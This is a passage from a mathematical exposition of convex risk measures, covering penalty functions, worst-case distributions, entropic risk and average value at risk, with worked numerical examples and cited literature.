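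When convexity fails, the formula gives the largest convex risk measure that lies below ρ, if there is one. In the running example, Value at Risk at level 0.3 accepts an arbitrarily large loss in the second outcome alone or in the third alone. Any distribution that gives either outcome positive probability therefore has an infinite penalty. Only (1, 0, 0) remains, so the formula gives the loss in the first outcome. For the position (0, −1, −1), the formula gives 0, while the Value at Risk is 1.

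### A two-outcome example

Suppose that there are two outcomes and that q is the probability of the second. The adversary may use the distribution (0.5, 0.5) free of charge or (0, 1) at a cost of 1, and may use no others. For a position that pays x₁ in the first outcome and x₂ in the second, the risk is

ρ(x₁, x₂) = max{ −(x₁ + x₂)/2, −x₂ − 1 }.

This rule could arise if a bank answers to two supervisors. One accepts positions that at least break even on average when the outcomes are equally likely. The other accepts positions that lose no more than 1 in the second outcome. The bank needs enough capital to satisfy both.

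The bet B = (1, −1) has an expected loss of 0 at even odds. If the second outcome is certain, the loss is 1, but subtracting the penalty of 1 for that scenario again gives 0, so the risk of B is 0. If the bank triples the bet, the loss in the second outcome is 3 and the penalty is still 1, so the risk rises to 2. Under a coherent measure, tripling a position triples its risk, so the risk would have stayed at 0.

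We can calculate the conjugate penalty from the acceptance set, which consists of the positions with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ −1. If q is at least 0.5, the acceptable position with the largest expected loss is B itself, which loses 1 with probability q and gains 1 with probability 1 − q. Its expected loss is 2q − 1. If q is less than 0.5, the positions (−t, t) are acceptable for every t ≥ 0, and their expected loss (1 − 2q)t has no upper limit. Hence

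α(q) = 2(q − 0.5) for q between 0.5 and 1, and α(q) = ∞ for q below 0.5.

This agrees with the original penalties at q = 0.5 and q = 1, but it also lets the adversary use everything in between. For four sizes of the bet, the adversary's expected loss minus penalty is:

| Position | q = 0.5, penalty 0 | q = 0.75, penalty 0.5 | q = 1, penalty 1 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½B = (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
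| B = (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2B = (2, −2) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3B = (3, −3) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The intermediate distribution never does better than both of the others, so allowing it at this price leaves the risk measure unchanged.

### The minimal penalty

The two penalties in the example represent the same risk measure, so a risk measure can have more than one penalty. As we saw at the start of the construction, any penalty that represents ρ must satisfy α(Q) ≥ E_Q[−X] − ρ(X) for every X. The conjugate is the smallest function that does so, and we therefore call it the minimal penalty.

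A penalty can exceed the minimal one at some q without changing the risk measure if, for every position, another q gives at least as large an expected loss minus penalty. In the example, any penalty of 0.5 or more at q = 0.75 gives the same risk measure. If the penalty there were 0.3, the bet B would have an expected loss minus penalty of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and its risk would rise from 0 to 0.2. Raising the penalty at either q = 0.5 or q = 1, however, would lower the risk of some position.

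Penalties that are not minimal often arise when several rules apply at once. Föllmer and Schied show that the maximum of several convex risk measures can be represented by a penalty that assigns each distribution the smallest of their separate penalties. In the earlier example with two supervisors, this gave a penalty of 0 at q = 0.5, 1 at q = 1, and infinity elsewhere. That penalty is not convex, so it cannot be minimal. On a finite space, a penalty that is finite somewhere is minimal exactly when it is convex and lower semicontinuous, because the Fenchel–Moreau theorem then applies to the penalty. On infinite spaces the question is harder, and *Characterization of the minimal penalty of a convex risk measure* (2012) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for minimality when the penalty allows only distributions compatible with a given reference measure.

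The acceptance-set formula is often the easiest way to find the minimal penalty. In the earlier example of a firm that may hold up to one unit of the hedge H = (−1, 0, 2), a position is acceptable if, after the best choice of hedge, it never loses. With h units of the hedge, the worst such position is −hH, whose expected loss under Q is h times the expected payoff of H. The firm chooses h between 0 and 1, so

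α(Q) = max{ 0, E_Q[H] } = max{ 0, 2Q₃ − Q₁ },

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the probabilities of the first and third outcomes. The adversary pays the profit that the firm would expect from the hedge under Q. If the third outcome is certain, the hedge earns 2, so the penalty is 2. For X = (2, 0, −4) this gives 4 − 2 = 2, and for 2X it gives 8 − 2 = 6, the same capital requirements as the direct calculation. Föllmer and Schied derive the corresponding penalty for a market in which the firm trades repeatedly, subject to convex limits on its holdings.

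### The worst-case distribution and the gradient

With the minimal penalty, the adversary can attain the supremum ρ(X) for every position X. The simplex is closed and bounded, the expected loss is continuous in Q, and the penalty is lower semicontinuous, so it cannot jump up at a limit. Any sequence of distributions whose expected loss minus penalty approaches the supremum therefore has a subsequence that converges to a distribution attaining it.

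The maximum may not be attained for other penalties. If the adversary in the running example may use only distributions that give each outcome positive probability, all with zero penalty, the expected loss of X never reaches its supremum of 4. The minimal penalty for the same risk measure is also zero on the boundary of the triangle, including the corner where the loss of 4 is certain, so the maximum is attained there. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) uses the attained form with the signs reversed, so that a player's utility is the minimum over Q of the expected reward plus the penalty.

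The worst-case distribution also gives the sensitivity of the risk to each payoff. Let Q be a worst-case distribution for X. The adversary may still use Q against any other position Y, so

ρ(Y) ≥ E_Q[−Y] − α(Q) = ρ(X) + E_Q[−(Y − X)].

The right-hand side is a straight-line function of Y that touches ρ at X and lies below or on it everywhere else. Its slope in the direction of outcome ω is −Q(ω). If ρ is differentiable at X, only one straight-line function can do this, so

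∂ρ/∂X(ω) = −Q(ω).

The worst-case distribution is minus the gradient of ρ, so an extra payment of 0.01 in an outcome with worst-case probability 0.3 lowers the capital requirement by about 0.003.

Where ρ has a kink, several straight-line functions touch it, and their slopes are called subgradients. Ruszczyński and Shapiro show that these slopes correspond exactly to the worst-case distributions, and that ρ is differentiable at X if and only if the worst-case distribution is unique. They also find that the rate of change of the risk in any direction D is the largest value of E_Q[−D] over the worst-case distributions Q.

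The bet B shows both cases. For 3B = (3, −3), the adversary makes the second outcome certain. Raising the second payoff by 0.1 lowers the risk from 2 to 1.9, while a small change in the first payoff has no effect. For ½B, the worst-case distribution is (0.5, 0.5), and raising either payoff by 0.1 lowers the risk by 0.05. At B itself, every q between 0.5 and 1 is equally good for the adversary. Raising the second payoff from −1 to −0.9 lowers the risk by only 0.05, but reducing it to −1.1 raises the risk by 0.1, because the adversary responds to each change with whichever of these distributions is worst for the holder.

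On a finite outcome space, a convex risk measure is differentiable everywhere except at kinks, which form a set of zero volume. These kinks matter in practice because minimizing a risk measure often leads to one. Strictly convex penalties such as relative entropy avoid them by giving each position a single worst-case distribution.

The gradient is also useful when the position depends on a decision, such as how much of an asset to buy. If the worst-case distribution at a given decision is unique and the payoffs change smoothly, we can find the derivative of the risk by holding that distribution fixed and differentiating the expected loss. A small change in the decision may also shift the worst-case distribution, but this shift has no first-order effect on the risk.

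### Coherent measures

Coherent measures are the convex risk measures whose minimal penalty takes only the values 0 and infinity. Suppose that ρ is coherent, so that ρ(kX) = kρ(X). Multiplying X by k > 0 multiplies the quantity E_Q[−X] − ρ(X) by k. If this quantity is positive for some X, then scaling up X makes it arbitrarily large, and α(Q) is infinite. If it is never positive, then α(Q) is 0, the value we obtain at X = 0. For the converse, suppose that the minimal penalty takes only these two values and let 𝒬 be the set of distributions where it is 0. The formula becomes

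ρ(X) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[−X],

which scales with X.

The ambiguity set 𝒬 contains the distributions that the adversary may choose without penalty. It is convex and closed because the minimal penalty is convex and lower semicontinuous. A distribution Q belongs to it exactly when ρ(X) ≥ E_Q[−X] for every position X. A coherent measure can have other representations. For instance, the largest loss over three outcomes is the worst case over the three corners of the triangle of distributions, and also over the whole triangle. *Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) notes that the minimal penalty corresponds to the largest set that represents the measure. A penalty of 0 at the corners and 5 everywhere else would also represent the largest loss, so the criterion applies only to the minimal penalty.

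In the hedging example, removing the one-unit limit makes the risk measure coherent. The firm can then scale up any expected profit from the hedge indefinitely, so α(Q) is infinite when E_Q[H] is positive and 0 otherwise. The worst case is therefore taken only over distributions under which the hedge does not make money on average.

The formula also shows how a convex measure behaves at different scales. Dividing the risk of kX by k gives

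ρ(kX)/k = sup over Q of { E_Q[−X] − α(Q)/k }.

Making a position k times larger has the same effect on the risk per unit as dividing the penalty by k. When ρ(0) = 0 and k is very small, the adversary can use only distributions whose penalty is zero or close to zero. When k is very large, any finite penalty becomes negligible, and only distributions with an infinite penalty are ruled out. For the bet B, the risk per unit is 0 up to k = 1 and then 1 − 1/k, which approaches 1, the loss in the second outcome. A supervisor who sets the penalty by looking at small positions will learn nothing about the risk the rule assigns to very large ones.

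### Infinite outcome spaces

Models with a continuous range of prices or an unlimited number of periods have infinitely many outcomes, and the proof then fails where it turns a linear function into a probability distribution. For bounded positions, the acceptance set is still closed if we measure the distance between two positions by the largest difference in their payoffs, and a hyperplane still separates it from an unacceptable position. But the linear function may correspond only to a finitely additive measure, whose probabilities add up over any finite number of separate events but not necessarily over infinitely many. On the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on, for example, a finitely additive measure can give each outcome probability 0 and the whole space probability 1. Föllmer and Weber report that if the adversary may use finitely additive measures, the theorem holds for every convex risk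 measure on bounded positions, and the adversary always reaches the maximum.

Some risk measures cannot be represented without these strange distributions. Let the outcomes be 1, 2, 3, ..., and let ρ(X) be the upper limit of the losses −X(n) as n grows, roughly the largest loss that keeps recurring. This ρ satisfies all three axioms and is coherent. Changing X on finitely many outcomes does not change ρ(X), so a position that loses k in outcome n and nothing elsewhere has zero risk. The penalty for a distribution Q is therefore at least kQ(n) for every k, which makes it infinite if Q(n) is positive. Every ordinary distribution gives some outcome positive probability, so its penalty is infinite and the adversary cannot use it.

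The Fatou property excludes this kind of rule. It requires that if the positions X₁, X₂ and so on stay within fixed bounds and converge to X, then

ρ(X) ≤ lim inf ρ(Xₙ).

In other words, the limit cannot be riskier than the positions that converge to it. The upper-limit rule violates this condition. Let Xₙ lose 1 in the first n outcomes and nothing after that. Each Xₙ has zero risk, but the sequence converges to a position that loses 1 in every outcome and has risk 1.

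Suppose a reference distribution P fixes which events are impossible. Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, argues that this requires little agreement, since regulators, banks and traders may disagree about the probabilities of events and still agree on which events can happen. He proved that a coherent measure on bounded positions is a worst case over ordinary distributions, all of which give probability 0 to the impossible events, exactly when it has the Fatou property. Föllmer and Schied extended the result to convex measures as Theorem 6 of their 2002 paper. Their proof is almost the same as in the finite case, except that the acceptance set must be closed in a weaker sense of convergence. This is automatic on a finite space and here follows from the Fatou property.

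The Fatou property can fail even when the adversary has an ordinary distribution available. Delbaen considers an adversary who may use P, a measure μ that gives probability 0 to each event in a sequence covering the whole space, and any mixture of the two. He chooses a position X that breaks even on average under P and has an expected loss of 1 under μ, so its risk is 1. If we keep the payoffs of X on the first n events and replace the rest by 0, the expected loss under μ is 0. As n grows, these shortened positions converge to X but their risks tend to 0, which violates the Fatou property because X has risk 1.

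Without a reference distribution, the Fatou property is necessary but not sufficient for a representation by ordinary distributions. In another of Delbaen's examples, the outcomes are the numbers between 0 and 1, and the risk of a position is its largest loss, ignoring losses confined to small sets. A set is small here if it lies in a union of countably many closed sets, none of which contains an interval. This risk measure has the Fatou property for positions that converge at every outcome. Any ordinary distribution used to represent it would have to give probability 0 to every small set, but no distribution on the interval does.

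Even with ordinary distributions, the adversary may be unable to reach the supremum, as *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) also points out. Suppose that the outcomes are again 1, 2, 3 and so on, that P gives each of them positive probability, and that risk is the supremum of the losses. A position that loses 1 − 1/n in outcome n has risk 1, but its expected loss under any ordinary distribution is less than 1. According to Föllmer and Weber, the adversary reaches the supremum for every bounded position if and only if the risk is continuous from below, which means that when positions increase towards a limit, their risks fall to the risk of that limit. The supremum of the losses is not continuous from below. A position that loses 1 in every outcome after the nth and 0 in the others has risk 1 for each n, but as n grows these positions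 increase to one that never loses, which has risk 0.

Unbounded losses cause a further difficulty. Delbaen shows that if the outcome space can be divided into events that each have arbitrarily small probability under P, no coherent measure is finite for every random payoff. He therefore allows the value +∞ for positions that no amount of capital can make acceptable. Restricting the payoffs avoids the problem. Föllmer and Weber report that if a convex risk measure is finite for every payoff whose absolute value has a finite average under P, it can be represented by ordinary distributions, and for each payoff one of them attains the maximum.

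Recent papers adapt the theorem to other kinds of positions. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) starts from the finitely additive version and treats the position itself as uncertain, defining its risk as the highest risk over a convex set of candidate positions. The new penalty comes from the worst expected loss over that set. *Risk Measures on Lipschitz Spaces* (2026) treats payoffs whose change between any two outcomes is at most proportional to the distance between them. These payoffs may be unbounded, and the theorem again requires a form of lower semicontinuity.

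## The relative-entropy penalty and exponential reweighting

The representation theorem leaves a wide choice of penalty functions. The best-known one makes the adversary pay for relative entropy,

KL(Q,P) = sum over ω of Q(ω) log( Q(ω)/P(ω) ).

The logarithm is natural, and outcomes with Q(ω) = 0 contribute nothing. If Q gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability 0 under P, the relative entropy is infinite. When the penalty is KL(Q,P)/θ for a fixed number θ > 0, the risk has an explicit formula,

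ρ(X) = (1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θX)],

called entropic risk. The parameter θ is the risk aversion: the larger it is, the less the adversary pays for a given change of probabilities. The formula replaces a search over all distributions with a single average under P. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, list applications in portfolio selection, robotics, control and the pricing of catastrophe insurance.

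A position X is acceptable under this measure when E_P[exp(−θX)] is at most 1. Föllmer and Schied started from this condition, with θ = 1, and found that the minimal penalty is relative entropy.

### Deriving the penalty and the worst case

Let Z = E_P[exp(−θX)], so that ρ(X) = (log Z)/θ, and define a new distribution by

Q*(ω) = P(ω) exp(−θX(ω)) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

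log( Q*(ω)/P(ω) ) = −θX(ω) − log Z.

Now average both sides under any distribution Q for which KL(Q,P) is finite. The left-hand side becomes KL(Q,P) − KL(Q,Q*), and the right-hand side becomes θE_Q[−X] − log Z. After dividing by θ and rearranging, we have

ρ(X) = E_Q[−X] − KL(Q,P)/θ + KL(Q,Q*)/θ.

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves this with Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

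−KL(Q,Q*) = sum of Q log(Q*/Q) ≤ log(sum of Q*) ≤ 0.

The adversary's expected loss minus the penalty therefore never exceeds ρ(X), and it equals ρ(X) only at Q = Q*. This proves the dual representation and shows that Q* is the unique worst-case distribution. For any other Q, the value falls short of ρ(X) by the last term, KL(Q,Q*)/θ. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains the result in essentially this way, without calculus or convexity theory.

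The penalty is also minimal. If Q gives positive probability to the same outcomes as P, the position X that pays −(1/θ) log(Q/P) in each outcome is just acceptable, because E_P[exp(−θX)] is the sum of the probabilities Q(ω), which is 1. The expected loss of X under Q is KL(Q,P)/θ, so the penalty for Q cannot be smaller than this.

The formula is much older than risk measures. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes it as essentially Gibbs's principle from statistical physics, and *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) calls Q* the Gibbs distribution. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) credits Donsker and Varadhan (1975) for the version on general outcome spaces. Dymetman points out that the same calculation gives the best policy in a common way of training language models, where a developer maximizes a reward minus a penalty for moving away from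 the original model. There the developer chooses Q and wants a high value of the objective for its own sake, so nobody plays the adversary.

### The running example

For P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), X = (2, 0, −4) and θ = 0.5, the factors exp(−θX) are 0.37, 1 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives 0.18, 0.30 and 1.48, which add up to 1.96. The logarithm of this sum is 0.674, and dividing by 0.5 gives a risk of 1.348. Dividing each of the three products by their sum gives the worst-case distribution, which appears here beside three alternatives:

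| Distribution Q | Expected loss | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the reference distribution | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 1 | 0.248 | 0.752 |
| (0.094, 0.153, 0.753), the worst case | 2.826 | 1.478 | 1.348 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 3.219 | 0.781 |

Going from the worst case to certainty of the bad outcome would add 1.17 to the expected loss but 1.74 to the penalty.

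Each extra unit of loss multiplies an outcome's weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The third outcome loses 4 more than the second, so the odds of the third against the second rise from 2:3 under P to almost 5:1 after reweighting. The adversary never removes an outcome, since the exponential factor is always positive.

The worst-case distribution is minus the gradient of the risk, so an extra payment of 0.01 in the third outcome lowers the capital requirement by about 0.0075, while the same payment in the first lowers it by 0.0009. When the payoffs depend on a decision, the gradient of the risk is an average of the gradients of the loss, weighted by exp(θ × loss). *Multilevel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Risk-Averse PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses this form to control physical systems with random inputs.

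Doubling the position raises the risk to 4.847, about 3.6 times its original value, and the adversary now gives the third outcome a probability of 0.967. Halving the position lowers the risk to 0.274, about a fifth of the original. Entropic risk is convex, but it is not coherent because it does not scale in proportion to the position. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless calls it coherent in passing.

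A holder who takes less than about 15 per cent of X needs no capital, because at that scale the average gain more than offsets the extra weight the risk measure gives to losses. But any position that can lose money under P becomes unacceptable if the holder scales it up far enough. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) studies this property, which coherent measures can lack.

### From the average loss to the largest loss

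Raising θ lowers the penalty on every distribution, so the risk can only rise. For X, it goes from nearly the expected loss to nearly the largest loss:

| θ | Worst-case probability of the third outcome | Risk | Expected loss plus θ/2 times variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.209 | −0.174 | −0.174 |
| 0.1 | 0.296 | 0.077 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.753 | 1.348 | 1.090 |
| 1 | 0.967 | 2.424 | 2.380 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 3.196 | 4.960 |
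| 10 | 1.000 | 3.839 | 25.600 |

The last column comes from expanding the exponential for small θ. Up to terms of order θ³,

log E_P[exp(−θX)] = −θE_P[X] + (θ²/2) Var_P(X),

and dividing by θ gives

ρ(X) ≈ E_P[−X] + (θ/2) Var_P(X).

As θ goes to 0, only the expected loss remains. The variance of X is 5.16, so the approximation is −0.2 + 2.58θ. It is exact for normally distributed payoffs, but for X it is already too low by 0.26 at θ = 0.5, and at θ = 2 it exceeds 4, the largest possible loss. (The close agreement at θ = 1 is a coincidence, as the curves cross near there.)

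The approximation ignores whether payoffs extend further above the mean or below it. The position (−1.6, 0.4, 4.4) is the mirror image of X around its mean, so it has the same mean of 0.2 and the same variance, but it often loses a little and occasionally gains a lot. At θ = 0.5 its entropic risk is 0.645, less than half that of X, while the approximation gives 1.09 for both.

For large θ, let L be the largest loss among outcomes that P considers possible, and let p be its probability. The average of exp(−θX) lies between p exp(θL) and exp(θL), so

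L − (1/θ) log(1/p) ≤ ρ(X) ≤ L.

As θ grows, both bounds approach L. The amount subtracted on the left is the adversary's penalty for making the largest loss certain. At θ = 0.5, this penalty is 27.6 for a loss with a one-in-a-million chance. A position that loses 20 with that probability and nothing otherwise has a risk of only 0.04, but the risk rises to 12.4 if the possible loss is 40.

The gap between the risk and the expected loss also has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the probabilities. *Lectures on Entropy* proves that KL(Q,P) ≥ d²/2, where d is the sum over outcomes of |Q(ω) − P(ω)|. If the best and worst payoffs differ by R, changing P to Q raises the expected loss by at most Rd/2 and incurs a penalty of at least d²/(2θ). The difference between these two bounds is greatest at d = θR/2, so the risk exceeds the expected loss by at most θR²/8. In the running example, R is 6 and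 the bound is 2.25, while the actual gap is 1.55.

### Independent positions

If X and Y are independent under P, the average of exp(−θ(X + Y)) is the product of the two separate averages. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The sum of two independent copies of X has a risk of 2.695, while 2X, whose two halves always lose together, has a risk of 4.847. With independent copies, the adversary reweights each copy separately and incurs a separate penalty for each.

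Föllmer and Knispel point out that the capital per position therefore does not fall as the number of independent positions in a portfolio grows. A thousand independent copies of X hardly ever lose money in total, yet at θ = 0.5 they require capital of 1,348.

This does not mean that entropic risk gives no credit for diversification. If the holder divides a single unit of money among n independent copies, the risk is

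nρ(X/n) = (n/θ) log E_P[exp(−(θ/n)X)],

which is the entropic risk of X with risk aversion θ/n. With two copies it is 0.548, and with a thousand it is about −0.199, almost the expected loss. The holder benefits from spreading a fixed amount over more ventures, but not from adding more ventures of the original size. An insurer that wants its capital per policy to fall as it sells more policies needs a different measure, such as the relative of entropic risk that gives the adversary a fixed budget of relative entropy instead of a price.

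Additivity comes close to characterizing the entropic family. Mu and colleagues consider rules that assign a number to every bounded random payoff, depend only on its distribution, give a sure amount its own value, never fall when payoffs improve, and add up over independent payoffs. They prove that every such rule is a weighted average of −ρ(X) over different values of θ. The average may include negative values of θ and the limits, which are the mean and the smallest and largest payoffs.

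A negative θ, which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2026) allows, describes someone who likes risk. With θ = −0.5, such a person values X at 1.045, far above its mean of 0.2. The dual formula then gives a best case instead of a worst case, with Q chosen to minimize the expected loss plus a penalty. The resulting rule is still monotone and translation invariant, but it is not convex.

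### Exponential utility

Expected-utility theory gives each payoff x a utility u(x) and ranks positions by their average utility. With the exponential utility function u(x) = 1 − exp(−θx), the expected utility of a position is

E_P[u(X)] = 1 − exp(θρ(X)).

The right-hand side falls as ρ(X) rises, so ranking positions from lowest to highest entropic risk also ranks them from highest to lowest expected utility. At θ = 0.5, expected utility is 0 for holding nothing, −0.147 for half of X and −0.962 for X, and the corresponding risks are 0, 0.274 and 1.348. Someone who trusts P completely and has this utility function therefore makes the same choices as someone who cares only about expected losses but guards against the adversary.

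The certainty equivalent of X, the sure amount with the same utility, is −ρ(X). The holder of X would pay up to 1.348 to get rid of it, even though it gains 0.2 on average. By the same calculation, the lowest premium an insurer would accept for taking over a loss is the entropic risk of that loss. Sadana and colleagues trace this "exponential premium" to Gerber's 1974 work.

Exponential functions are the only utility functions with diminishing returns whose certainty equivalents lead to convex risk measures, apart from the limiting case of a straight line. Föllmer and Knispel attribute this result to de Finetti. Translation invariance requires that adding m to every payoff also add m to the certainty equivalent. The functions u(x) and u(x + m) must then rank positions the same way for every m, so one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Linear and exponential functions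 are the only continuous, increasing functions that satisfy this condition.

### Impossible outcomes

An outcome to which P gives probability 0 has no effect on entropic risk, because the adversary incurs an infinite penalty for giving it positive probability. Suppose we add a fourth outcome to the running example, and the holder loses 1,000 in that outcome. If its probability is 0, the risk at θ = 0.5 remains 1.348. If its probability is one in a million, the risk is about 972, and if it is one in a trillion, still about 945.

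At θ = 0.5, misstating the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of ten changes the risk by at most 4.6, but leaving the catastrophe out of P can change it by almost the whole loss. When P is built from past records, anything that has not yet happened gets probability 0, so missing outcomes are a greater concern than errors in the probabilities of rare ones.

### Choosing the risk aversion

The product θX must be a pure number, so θ has units of one over money. If the payoffs in the example are in thousands of euros, a θ of 0.5 becomes 0.0005 when we convert them to euros. An analyst who converts the payoffs but forgets to convert θ gets a capital requirement of 3,997 euros, nearly the largest loss, instead of 1,348.

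One way to choose θ is to ask how much someone would pay to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 1. An answer of 0.24 implies θ = 0.5. But the person must then also refuse every even-odds bet with a possible loss above 1.39, however large the prize. This is because a bet is acceptable only if the average of exp(−θX) is at most 1, and a possible loss of l alone contributes ½exp(θl) to that average. For someone holding a thousand copies of X, θ = 0.001 might be more sensible, giving a risk of −197, close to the expected loss of −200.

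Inferring θ from people's choices is also difficult. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) studies models in which people usually choose the option with higher expected utility but make more mistakes when the two utilities are close. Suppose Ann has θ = 1 and Ben has θ = 0.5, with utilities (1 − exp(−θx))/θ, and each chooses between nothing and an even chance of winning or losing 1. In a standard logit model with the same noise for both, Ann takes the safe option 63 per cent of the time and Ben 56 per cent. Adding 3 to every payoff leaves the entropic comparison unchanged, but it shrinks Ann's utility differences by a factor of 20 and Ben's by only 4.5. In the model, Ann now chooses the safe option 50.7 per cent of the time and Ben 51.4 per cent, so Ann appears less risk-averse than Ben even though her θ is higher.

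Sung and Wincelberg prove that exponential utility leads to such reversals even if each person has a different pattern of mistakes, and that applying the noise to certainty equivalents does not prevent them. An estimate of θ can therefore depend on the stakes in the experiment. They recommend mixtures of two exponential utilities, among other alternatives. But by de Finetti's result, a supervisor who adopted such a mixture would lose translation invariance and could no longer interpret the certainty equivalent as required capital.

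### Heavy-tailed losses

With infinitely many outcomes, the average of exp(−θX) can be infinite, and then no amount of capital makes the position acceptable. Sadana and colleagues give the example of insurance losses with a gamma distribution of shape 10 and scale 0.24, whose mean is 2.4. The entropic risk is −(10/θ) log(1 − 0.24θ) when θ is below 1/0.24, or about 4.17, and infinite otherwise. It is 2.56 at θ = 0.5, 3.27 at θ = 2 and 8.05 at θ = 4.

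The threshold follows from the adversary's trade-off between expected loss and the penalty. The probability of a gamma loss near a large value x falls roughly like exp(−x/0.24), so concentrating the distribution there incurs a penalty of about x/(0.24θ) and makes the expected loss about x. When θ exceeds 1/0.24, the expected loss exceeds the penalty, and the adversary does better the larger x is.

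For a lognormal loss, whose logarithm is normally distributed, the penalty grows only like the square of log x. The risk is therefore infinite for every positive θ, even though the loss has finite moments of every order. Capping the loss makes the risk finite, but the lower bound L − (1/θ) log(1/p) shows that when the cap is high, the risk depends mainly on the cap.

Switching to another additive measure cannot repair this. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, considers rules that give a finite value to every distribution with a finite p-th moment, that is, a finite average of |X|^p. The rules must add up over independent positions, assign each sure amount its own value, and never rate a position as better because its payoffs are spread more widely around the same average. If p is less than 2, the only such measure of risk is the expected loss. If p is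 2 or more, a nonnegative multiple of the variance can be added, but any positive multiple violates monotonicity, because a free lottery ticket with a large enough prize would again count as a liability.

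## Limits on reweighting and other divergence penalties

Entropic risk can be infinite because nothing limits the factor by which the adversary may multiply a probability. Average value at risk sets a ceiling on the factor. At level λ, a number above 0 and at most 1, the adversary may use any distribution with

Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/λ for every outcome ω

without penalty, and may use no others. The measure is therefore coherent. It is finite for every position whose payoff has a finite average size, because no loss can have more than 1/λ times its original weight.

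### Average value at risk

The usual definition does not mention an adversary. It takes the average of Value at Risk over all levels up to λ:

AVaR_λ(X) = (1/λ) ∫ VaR_γ(X) dγ, with γ running from 0 to λ.

In the running example, P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and X = (2, 0, −4). Value at Risk is 4 at levels below 0.2 and 0 at levels from 0.2 up to 0.5. For λ = 0.4, half the levels between 0 and 0.4 give 4 and half give 0, so the average is 2. Föllmer and Weber list three other names for this measure: conditional value at risk, tail value at risk and expected shortfall. They also note its prominent role in the Swiss Solvency Test, which sets capital requirements for insurers.

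The average covers the worst 40 per cent of the probability, rescaled to add up to 1. The adversary gets the same distribution by raising the probability of the worst outcome to its ceiling, then that of the next worst, until the total reaches 1. At λ = 0.4 the ceilings are 1.25, 0.75 and 0.5. The third outcome gets 0.5 and the second gets the remaining 0.5, so the worst-case distribution is (0, 0.5, 0.5) and its expected loss is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

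Rockafellar and Uryasev made the measure easy to compute with a formula that has a single unknown number t:

AVaR_λ(X) = min over t of { t + E_P[(−X − t)⁺]/λ },

where y⁺ is the larger of y and 0. One can think of t as money set aside in advance, with a charge of 1/λ for each unit by which the loss exceeds it. The function of t is made of straight pieces that meet at the three possible losses, so it is enough to check those:

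| t | Average excess loss | Total at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8 | −2 + 4.5 = 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

The minimum is again 2. To see why the formula works, take any t and any Q that respects the ceilings. Then

E_Q[−X] = t + E_Q[−X − t] ≤ t + E_Q[(−X − t)⁺] ≤ t + E_P[(−X − t)⁺]/λ.

Both inequalities become equalities if Q gives zero probability to losses below t and the maximum allowed probability to losses above t. The distribution (0, 0.5, 0.5) does this for t = 0.

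The common description of average value at risk as the average loss given that the loss exceeds Value at Risk is correct for continuous distributions but not for the example. There, Value at Risk at level 0.4 is 0. The average of the losses above 0 is 4, and the average of the losses of at least 0 is 1.6. Average value at risk lies between these two averages because the worst 40 per cent includes only two thirds of the second outcome's probability.

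Some papers state the level the other way round. *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (Chen and Xu, 2026) uses a confidence level that corresponds to 1 − λ, and its X is a loss. A reader who put 0.4 into its formula would get 1, the average over the worst 60 per cent, instead of 2.

### Mixtures and spectral measures

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the average value at risk at different levels. Giving equal weight to λ = 1, where average value at risk is the expected loss, and λ = 0.4 yields a risk of 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 for X. The worst-case distribution is the equally weighted average of P and (0, 0.5, 0.5), which is (0.25, 0.4, 0.35). Every spectral measure averages the possible losses, giving larger losses at least as much weight, relative to their probability, as smaller ones.

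Föllmer and Weber describe another example, proposed by Cherny and Madan, which is the expected largest loss among n independent copies of the position. With two copies of X, the largest loss is 4 with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and −2 with probability 0.5² = 0.25, so the risk is 4 × 0.36 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.94. This measure may be easier to explain to a board than a choice of λ.

Spectral measures are the building blocks of all coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of payoffs under P. Suppose that there are n equally likely outcomes. Rearranging the payoffs leaves their distribution unchanged, so an adversary who may use Q may also use any rearrangement of its probabilities. The most damaging arrangement gives the largest probability to the largest loss, the next largest to the next loss, and so on. Any decreasing list of this kind is a mixture of lists that put 1/k on each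 of the k worst outcomes. For three outcomes, for instance,

(0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = 0.2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (½, ½, 0) + 0.6 × (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

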